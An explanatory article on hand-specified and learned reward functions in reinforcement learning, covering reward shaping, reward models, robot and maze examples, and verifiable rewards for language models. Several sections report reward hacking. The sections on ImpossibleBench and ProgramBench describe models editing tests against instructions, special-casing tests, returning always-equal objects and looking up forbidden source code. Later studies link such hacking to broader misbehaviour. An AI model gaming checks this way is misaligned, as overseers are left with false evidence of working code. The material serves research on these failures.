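# Learned and hand-specified reward functions in reinforcement learning: what a reward network can and cannot capture

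## What a reward function is and the ways to obtain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and after each step it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an office-tidying robot might receive +1 for every empty can it picks up.

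A hand-specified reward function is an explicit rule that a designer writes, often in a few lines of code. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the rule would have to work from a robot's sensor readings. The alternative is a reward network, a neural network that outputs the reward and whose weights are trained on data. Such a network may capture things its designer could not put into words, but its weights are much harder to interpret than a rule. Researchers have studied how closely a reward network can match the intended goal, meaning what the designer wants achieved whether or not any reward function specifies it, in mice in a labyrinth, video games, small mazes and language models.

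### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, explains that for the process to be Markov, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

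What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 maximizes only the next reward, and that later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return.

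A reward is the number the agent receives for a single step, while the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The value function gives this expected return for every state. When a chess program plays a queen sacrifice that forces mate five moves later, it earns no reward for that move, but the value of the resulting position is close to the maximum. Most of the difficulty of reinforcement learning is in working out these values, which the agent has to do from the rewards the designer supplies.

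### Goals with a structure

Suppose an agent must fetch a key and then leave a room by a locked exit. Leaving is the terminal goal, which the designer wants for its own sake. Getting the key is an instrumental goal, which matters only because the key opens the exit. Once the agent has the key, it should stop seeking keys and go to the exit. Goal structure consists of the terminal and instrumental goals, their order, and the points at which the agent should switch from one to the next.

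A reward function can produce the right behaviour here without mentioning the key. Suppose it gives a reward of 10 for leaving and 0 for anything else, with γ = 0.9. An agent standing in front of the exit with the key is one step from the reward, so the value of its state is 10. If the agent is in the same spot but the key is two steps away, it needs five steps: two to the key, two back and one out. The value of its state is then 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. Values rise as the agent approaches the key, so a well-trained agent will fetch it, provided the state records whether the agent is holding the key.

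Now suppose the designer tries to help by giving the agent a reward of 3 for every key it picks up. If the room holds several keys, or if the agent can drop a key and pick it up again, it has a reason to stay, and picking up keys becomes an end rather than a means. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against this with the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and so might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. It advises using reward to specify what the agent should achieve, never how.

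### Learning a reward from data

In code, a reward network takes the place of the hand-written rule. *Reward Networks*, a manual page for the reward-learning software library imitation, describes a network that takes in the state, the action, the next state and a flag for whether the episode has ended. A wrapper then replaces the environment's own reward with the network's output. The source of the training data differs from project to project.

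One way to obtain a reward function is to infer it from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour, as in the mouse studies. A common version assumes that the demonstrator follows a path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, a form that holds when the environment has no randomness. High-reward paths are then likely, and low-reward paths are rare but possible. Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train one network to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. That network's output supplies the reward, and the agent trains on this reward to make its steps harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. The method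 needs a demonstrator who is good at the task, and many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations.

Comparisons are easier for people to provide. A person picks the better of two examples of behaviour, which is possible even for a task the person could not perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints. A reward network trained on these judgements is called a reward model, and language-model developers use reward models widely. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their case for the approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer is no easier than giving it.

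To get from choices to numbers, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the first of two items wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(R), divide through by exp(R₁), and the formula becomes

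P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the network gives the two examples. Equal totals give 0.5. A difference of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. Only the difference enters, so adding 100 to both totals changes nothing; Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts who wins. Training adjusts the network until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for carelessness, by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Under that assumption a difference of 2 predicts 0.84, and no difference, however large, predicts more than 0.95.

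The third source of a reward function is the success of earlier training runs, which requires no demonstrator or judge. An inner loop trains an agent from scratch on the current reward network. An outer loop then measures the agent's performance with an outside score, adjusts the network's weights, and starts again with a new agent. Over many repetitions, the network learns to reward whatever helps agents score well, which may be very different from the score itself. For example, it might reward early exploration if agents that explore tend to do better later. Someone still has to specify the outside score by hand, so mistakes in specification can occur there instead of in the reward function.

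### A bonus that changes the goal, and one that does not

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may almost never reach the end. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The added rewards should ideally speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but they do not always do so.

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Cell 4 is the exit, worth 10, and entering it ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. To encourage the agent to set off in the right direction, the designer adds a bonus of 2 on each entry to cell 1. An agent that walks straight to the exit collects 2 on its first step and 10 on its fourth:

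2 + 10 × 0.9³ = 9.29

An agent that steps into cell 1, back out, in again and so on for ever collects 2 on every other step:

2 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁴ + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53

So the best policy never leaves. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal, and it is hard to spot by reading the rule. The agent would have walked out with any bonus below about 1.71. With the bonus at 2, a less far-sighted agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would also have walked out, because the straight walk would earn it 7.12 and staying would earn it 5.56.

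Misspecified rewards also cause problems outside toy corridors. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. On each step from s to a next state s′, add

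F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment. It is also the only kind of addition with that guarantee: any other may spoil the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (A bonus of 1 in the corridor is not of this form and does no harm there, but that takes a calculation about this particular corridor.)

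The reason is that the added terms cancel. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) from the first step and the −γΦ(s₁) from the second wipe each other out, and so on down the path. After N steps all that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every path from a given start, so it cannot favour one path over another. On an endless path, the other term goes to zero if potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. On a path that ends, it vanishes only if the final state has potential 0. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this condition is easy to miss. His example has two exits, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the shaped reward for the last step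 is 109 at the first exit and 900 at the second.

In the corridor example, let Φ be 2/0.9, about 2.22, in cell 1 and 0 everywhere else, including the exit. Entering cell 1 still gives a reward of 0.9 × 2.22 = 2. Leaving it in either direction now gives a penalty of 2.22, which is discounted to 2 because it comes one step later. The reward and penalty cancel, so each trip in and out adds nothing to the return.

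| Reward function | Straight to the exit | In and out of cell 1 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Exit only | 7.29 | 0 |
| Exit, plus 2 on each entry to cell 1 | 9.29 | 10.53 |
| Exit, plus the potential-based bonus | 7.29 | 0 |

This potential removes the loop but doesn't help a learner much either. A better one sets Φ in each cell to the best return available from there: 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 0 to 3, and 0 at the exit. The total reward for every step to the right is then exactly 0, even for the step that earns the exit's 10, while every attempt to go left gets between −1.90 and −0.73. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore find its way out. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is a rough guess at them. Ng and colleagues tried such guesses on a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, much like the key and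 the exit, with a potential that rose with each flag collected. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a standard learning algorithm, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with Φ as its first estimate of the values. A guess is therefore harmless, because the agent corrects the estimate with experience.

A faulty hand-written reward can also be the starting point for a learned one. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's rule and train a network on comparisons to output a correction to it. When the rule ranks two examples wrongly, the correction could raise the reward of the better one or lower that of the worse one. Their method tends to lower the worse one's reward, because most known cases of reward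 hacking come from rules that give too much reward for something. In the corridor example, deducting 2 for each step backwards would be enough to correct the rule.

### Three tests of whether a reward captures a goal

The least demanding test of a learned reward function is whether it fits the data. A reward learned from demonstrations should lead an agent to behave as the demonstrator did, and one learned from comparisons should predict choices outside its training data. A hand-specified reward has no data to fit, but one can still check whether it produces the behaviour its author intended.

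A learned reward can pass a test of the agent's behaviour and still be wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, and the user is satisfied. If A then becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A correct reward can also fail the test if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it.

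A second test is therefore whether the reward ranks behaviours as the designer would, including behaviours the agent does not currently show. The corridor's bonus of 2 fails this test because it ranks endless pacing above leaving. When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, Gleave and colleagues' EPIC measure can compare it with the learned reward without training any agent. EPIC removes potential-based shaping from both reward functions and then computes how well the remainders correlate over a broad sample of steps. A small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent would lose by training on the learned reward, even in a new environment, provided the sample covers the steps that agents will take there. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the sample may also include impossible steps, whose rewards are often arbitrary and distort the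 comparison. Outside benchmarks, there is seldom a true reward to compare with, so the designer has to judge particular cases instead.

The retraining test is the hardest to pass by luck. It involves freezing the finished reward, training a new agent on it from scratch, and checking whether that agent does what the designer intended. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that this test is not redundant, even though reward learning from comparisons already trains an agent along the way. The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a known true reward, and generated comparisons from that reward by the Bradley-Terry formula. It varied the original agent's training during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million steps while holding the number of comparisons constant. More training made the original agent better and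 the newly trained agents worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because a skilled agent supplies mostly examples of skilled behaviour. The network then learns fine distinctions among good runs but little about how to improve on bad ones, which every new agent starts with. In a second experiment that shows the mechanism more clearly, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. It mostly stayed there, so the data contained little information about the outer room, and single reward networks sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards to it. This did not affect the original agent, but some new agents ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five networks fixed the problem in this small environment. Both tasks are simple, and they do not claim that averaging would work at a larger scale.

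A stricter form of the test changes the environment before retraining. In the corridor with the ideal potential, moving right always earns 0 and moving left always earns a negative reward. A network could learn these values as rewards for pressing the agent's "right" and "left" buttons, and they would perfectly explain a demonstrator's walk to the exit. If the buttons' wiring were then swapped, the network would still penalise "left", so a new agent would press "right" forever and stay against the wall of cell 0. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of inverse reinforcement learning tends towards this kind of reward, which grades each action by what was best in the original environment. They also prove that a reward that keeps the correct policy optimal under every possible change of dynamics must depend only on the state, as "10 for reaching cell 4" does. This is a restriction, because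 some goals concern how an agent acts.

A flawed learned reward can also produce a good policy in a changed environment. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), the true reward was 1 for reaching and covering a goal block in a small grid, but the network had learned something else that correlated with it. Adding a second goal block distorted the network's outputs, yet the reward still produced a good policy. Adding an object that destroyed the goal would have drawn the agent to that object, for a true return of 0. Retraining in one changed environment is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is sound, since it can miss failures that other changes would expose.

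## Hand-specified rewards: a boat race, a marble labyrinth and coding tests

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats around a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route rather than for completing the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how its researchers trained an agent on this score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

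Looping earns more reward for the same reason as pacing in the corridor, because the agent can hit targets without limit but can finish the race only once. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This mostly fits, but in OpenAI's account the points were the whole reward, not an addition to a correct one. The researchers used the game's existing score, which works well enough for human players because they already know that they are in a race.

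OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also warned that a reward network could have regions of high reward that match no sensible goal, so an agent might exploit the learned reward too.

### A boat race for language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a miniature version of the problem. Their Boat Race is a small circuit drawn in text characters. An agent receives reward for entering arrow tiles in the intended direction, while a hidden score, which it never sees, measures whether it is getting round the circuit. The prompt shows the grid and lists the possible moves but does not explain the aim. (Sizes such as 7B give a model's parameters in billions.)

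| Model | What it did | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no extra training | Stepped on and off one arrow tile | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no extra training | Completed laps | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, trained on the observed reward | Stepped on and off one arrow tile | about 22 | about 0 |

GPT-5-mini kept going back and forth even after its reasoning mentioned the pattern. But its loop earned less than half the reward of the laps, so this looks more like confusion than reward hacking. The trained models are better evidence of reward hacking. They started near the floor on both measures, and training raised the observed reward while leaving the hidden score far below what laps would earn. This may be because the observed reward hardly distinguishes a loop, which earns about 22 in the table, from a lap, which earns about 24. Çağatan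 and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration. The models could interpret the grid well enough to find the nearest source of reward at once, but they never tried a full lap. In another environment, a prompt urging the model to explore delayed its use of a forbidden shortcut but did not prevent it.

Even a correct reward did not guarantee that a model would learn the task. In Island Navigation, the agent loses 1 point per step, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal and headed for it. Training reinforced this mistake because entering the water quickly led to fewer penalties than a long, unsuccessful search. One 14B run did learn to reach the goal.

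### A reward for progress

The BRIO labyrinth is a tilting board with walls and holes. The player turns two knobs to steer a steel ball from start to finish without letting it drop. Bi and D'Andrea (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Learning to Solve a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, replaced the knobs with motors, mounted a camera above the board and trained a robot at ETH Zurich to play. They traced the route marked on the board as a chain of waypoints. At each time step k, the program finds the point on this path nearest to the ball and measures its distance from the start, l(k). The reward is the progress since the last step:

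r = l(k+1) − l(k)

This is a dense reward, since the robot receives a signal at every step and not only at the finish. It also pays for something the robot could do repeatedly, yet it does not invite the boat's trick, because a ball that rolls back loses what it gained by rolling forward. The formula is close to the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, with l as the potential. Splitting it up makes the difference visible:

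l(k+1) − l(k) = [γl(k+1) − l(k)] + (1 − γ)l(k+1)

The part in square brackets is that bonus, which is harmless as long as the run continues. The rest is a small reward at every step for being far along the path. The robot therefore does best by getting the ball far along early, although the rule has no term for time. The rule also doesn't penalise leaving the marked line, because the ball's fastest route may differ from it. The trained robot did leave the line, bouncing the ball off walls to redirect it.

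The reward still had a loophole. Progress depends only on the nearest point of the path, so a ball that jumps to a later stretch earns the reward for all the skipped distance in one step. Bi and D'Andrea list skipping parts of the maze as cheating and present the countermeasure as part of the design. As with a fall into a hole, the episode ends and all future rewards are 0. Pasini (2023), in *ETH Zurich researchers created an AI robot that beats humans at labyrith*, adds that the robot did discover shortcuts during training, and that the two researchers had to step in and explicitly instruct it not to take them. That instruction took the form of the rule that ends the episode.

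Training took 1 million time steps, or 5.05 hours at 55 steps a second, with a person putting the ball back after each episode. The robot succeeded in 76 per cent of 50 test runs. Its successful runs averaged 15.73 seconds, against a human record of 15.95. The later public announcement gave a time of 14.48 seconds after 6.06 hours of practice, against a human record of 15.41 (The Next Web, 2023). In a talk, D'Andrea (2025) advertised a version that could beat any human after one hour.

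When the ball falls into a hole, the robot loses only the progress it could still have made, so some risks are worth taking for speed, and the robot steered the ball very close to certain holes. Bi and D'Andrea attribute failed runs to this greediness. They also found that longer training raised the success rate, so the reward was not the only cause. A designer who cared more about reliability than record times would have wanted an extra penalty for falls.

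### Reward design by trial and error

That reward suited one robot and one learning algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined how well such a reward works with other algorithms and in other settings. Designers usually try a reward, watch the agent and adjust the reward. Of the 24 experts surveyed for the paper, 92 per cent had made their latest reward function this way.

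The test task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry, so the true measure of success is 1 point for each step without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. To help the agent, a designer can instead choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

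Booth and colleagues removed some such reward functions that were obviously wrong and trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing it from 0.99 to 0.5 gave 0.04. Comparing two learning rates gave 0.11. Knowing which rewards worked best in one setting was therefore almost no help in another.

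Some of this is expected, since the corridor showed that changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. That does not explain the effect of the algorithm or of the learning rate, which only sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. For 107 rewards that practitioners had written, the taus between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a total true score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Part of that gap was luck, but a repeat with 30 new runs still put DDQN's average above about 95,000 and A2C's below about 59,000.

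The second half of the work was a study of 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Every available algorithm could have learned from the true measure, yet 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 rewards was the correct one. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 14, so 53 per cent of participants had written a reward that failed to encode a task of a few squares.

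The most common cause was scoring each state by how good it seemed, which 83 per cent of participants did. One of them gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks sensible on its own. An agent that does this collects 0.3 on most steps, while one that leaves to eat must eventually walk back hungry and thirsty at −1 a step. The agent maximises the reward it accumulates over time, but only 30 per cent of participants mentioned how rewards add up.

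Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts (68 per cent) overfitted their reward, meaning that they tuned it to one algorithm or setting at the expense of others. These 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The criterion is strict, because a final choice counts as overfitted if it does much worse under a single algorithm, which the participant may never have used. The 53 per cent figure, which comes from the same small task, is more worrying because it concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, and changing the algorithm cannot fix that.

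### Programmed checks for language models

Developers of language models also choose between a rule and a reward network. Reward models are common for judging conversation, but for mathematics and code several developers have gone back to rules, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the expected output for particular inputs.

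According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation, and a reward model for other tasks, such as creative writing. For the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added together two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. It kept reward networks out of this training because it had seen models hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the networks would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

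The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) agrees that such a simple reward leaves little room for hacking, but adds that rules can fail in corner cases. Better scores after training also do not prove that the rule was sound. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites the finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

Unit tests are a weaker check than answer matching, because a handful of tests cannot cover everything a program should do. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit this weakness. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if the task implies that a function should return 2, the altered test passes only if it returns 3. A model can pass the altered tests only by violating the task, so its pass rate measures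 how often it cheats. The researchers instructed models to put the task first and to stop and report a faulty test.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks from large software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests, against instructions. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, code that changed its answer according to how many times the test had called it, or code that returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

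Cheating rates depended heavily on the setup. On one set of puzzles, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On a set of larger tasks, letting it flag a problem for a human and stop cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered the models' honest performance. Instructions do not always prevent cheating. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models must rebuild existing programs from scratch, the system prompt forbids it. When the models had internet access, a panel of AI judges still flagged 20 to 36 per cent of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the models had looked up the source code.

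### Training on a flawed check

Those experiments tested models that had already been trained, and it is less clear whether training on a flawed check teaches a model to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 per cent of the new cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5 per cent.

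Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, produced hacking more reliably in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They left three loopholes in a coding environment, and the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them in most runs. When the models were instead trained beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes and the prompt gave no hints, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models did not. In both this project and EleutherAI's, mentioning the loopholes in the prompt made a large difference, even when the prompt asked the model not to use them.

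Golechha and colleagues used open models to try to reproduce a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models which learned to hack their coding rewards also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The effect appeared inconsistently. Among the runs that had learned to hack from documents alone, the overall rate of misbehaviour was between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent, and a single test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a clear rise in misbehaviour when hacking began, and none in runs that never hacked. The rise was smaller when prompts had presented hacking as acceptable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to hack but generalised very little beyond taking easy rewards. It is not yet known which features of training explain these different results.

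A checker's error rate is a poor guide to how much reward hacking it will cause. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that earlier work found training robust to errors in up to 20 per cent of verdicts, while other work found that training amplified hacking. Its own experiment keeps the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed, varies how many problems share the same wrong answer, and finds more hacking when more problems share it. If a checker wrongly accepts a different answer for each problem, the model has to discover these answers one by one, but if the checker accepts "0" everywhere, the model can learn to answer "0" and be rewarded on every problem in the training set.

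How lenient a reward is also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares an exact reward with seven versions, each with one stage of the calculation deliberately corrupted. Training on one over-lenient version lowered true reward in every replication, and a lenient version built differently did more damage. Rewards based only on the outcome reached their maximum within a few steps, after which the model had nothing left to learn from.

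### Writing tests instead of a reward

In software engineering, test-driven development means writing the tests before the program. Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, apply the idea to agents. The designer writes two kinds of test, which evaluate a whole run rather than single steps. Pass-fail tests define success, for example "the robot's height stays above 1.2". Indicative tests return a number, such as average speed, to guide learning. The designer does not have to weigh the tests against each other. A network learns the reward from them, so the method combines hand specification with reward learning.

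To train the network, the program compares pairs of runs. The run that passes more pass-fail tests wins. If both pass the same number, the program goes through those tests from the lowest past pass rate to the highest until it finds one that only one run passed. If there is none, it compares the indicative tests, starting with the measure that has improved least so far. Two runs that pass everything count as equal, even if one is faster. The network fits the results of these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, as a reward model fits human choices, and a second network divides each run's total into rewards for single steps.

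On simulated robots, the method mostly matched or beat the benchmark's hand-written rewards, though it learned more slowly at first. With a different learning algorithm, it fell well short on some tasks. In one task, a two-legged robot has to run with its body upright and high enough. The benchmark's reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, but the agent trained on it still ran too low. The test-driven agent ran as fast and met both requirements, although less steadily.

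Yu and colleagues prove that training moves the agent closer to passing every test if the learned totals are never lower for runs that are closer to passing. Nobody can compute that closeness, so the order of comparisons is a heuristic that the proof does not cover. They also built their tests from the components of the benchmark's reward, so someone had already decided what to measure.

Judging whole runs guards against the habit of scoring single states. In CoastRunners, a pass-fail test for crossing the finish line would rank any completed race above any number of circles in the lagoon. But until a boat finishes, every run fails that test, and the ranking depends on the indicative tests. If one of those is the game score, the agent goes back to circling in the lagoon.

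### Where a written rule is the better choice

A rule is easier to inspect and repair than a network. For example, one extra condition stopped the marble robot's shortcuts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such flaws before training by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many odd inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. A code checker may, for instance, run only the tests that the model can see, or accept printed output as proof that a function works. For errors that remain during training, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes having people audit some of the responses for correctness and using their verdicts to correct the training updates.

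A rule also applies in places no agent has visited. The corridor's "10 for reaching cell 4" does not depend on data, so it has no gaps like the one for the barely explored room in McKinney and colleagues' experiment.

Hand specification is the better choice when a program can check success directly, as with a numerical answer or the position of a ball, and the agent succeeds often enough by chance to learn from it. If success is too rare, a measure of progress that falls when the agent goes backwards is safer than a bonus it can collect repeatedly. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward function to define the task and judge the agent, and another to tune for a particular algorithm. If OpenAI's benchmark had also recorded finishing times, it would have shown that the boat was not a good racer.

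Nobody has a rule for scoring helpfulness or good prose, so DeepSeek-R1's final training stage kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this was feasible only because earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

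## Rewards inferred from mice in a labyrinth

In the cases so far, a designer knew the goal but had difficulty writing it down. With an animal, researchers see only behaviour and have to infer the goal from it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, he suggested using it to model people and animals, because such models are hard to specify directly. Recordings of mice in a labyrinth are a good test case. Since 2022, three research groups have fitted four kinds of reward function to these recordings.

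### One night in the maze

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected an ordinary mouse cage to a dark maze by a short tunnel and left each mouse alone there for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree, with six levels of T-junctions. Each arm of a junction leads to another junction or, at the last level, to a dead end. This gives 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes. A port at one dead end released a drop of water when a mouse poked it with its nose, then released no more for 90 seconds. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only from the port. Ten others had water in their cage and got none from the port. The researchers left one of this second group out of the analysis because it hardly entered the maze.

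All the thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds, without any training. The direct route from the entrance requires six correct choices among three options each, so a mouse choosing at random would take it on average once in 729 attempts. After the mice had received about ten drops of water, their rate of wrong turns had fallen to roughly a third of its initial level. Late in the night, about 75 per cent of trips from the entrance to the port were perfect, and the fastest took two seconds.

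Drinking nevertheless took up little of the night. Rosenberg and colleagues divided the time in the maze into direct runs to the water, direct runs to the exit and everything else, which they called exploration. The thirsty mice explored for 84 per cent of their time, and the others for 95 per cent. Even late in the night, when the thirsty mice knew the way well, they still explored for 75 per cent of the time. After a drink they usually explored further instead of going home.

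An engineer building an artificial mouse might give it a reward of 1 for each drop of water and 0 for everything else, which is in effect the reward the experiment provided. An agent trained on this would learn the fast run to the port, but it would have no reason to do anything in particular for the 90 seconds after each drink, as long as it came back in time. The real mice explored in a consistent way. On average, a mouse needed about 83 visits to dead ends to see half of the 64. A walker that turned at random would need about 139 visits, and one with a perfect memory would need 32. Mice with water in their cage were just as efficient as thirsty ones, so thirst does not explain the exploration. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that mice find patrolling rewarding in itself.

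### From choices back to rewards

Most of the work on these recordings builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the common version mentioned earlier. Entropy measures randomness, and the method assumes that the animal's choices are as random as its pursuit of reward allows, so high-reward paths are likely but not certain.

The procedure starts from a guess at the reward r(s) of every node s. It then computes how good each action a is at that node:

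Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′)

Here s′ is the node that the action leads to, and V(s′) is its value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value under the best policy is the largest Q at s′. The maximum-entropy version instead uses the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions at s′. The result is somewhat higher than the largest Q, because having several good options raises the value. Each node's value depends on the values of its neighbours, so the program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

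Next, the program predicts the probability of each action by dividing that action's exp(Q) by the sum of exp(Q) over all actions at that node. If the three ways out of a junction have Qs of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Larger rewards mean more predictable behaviour. If the Qs were twice as large, the probabilities would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

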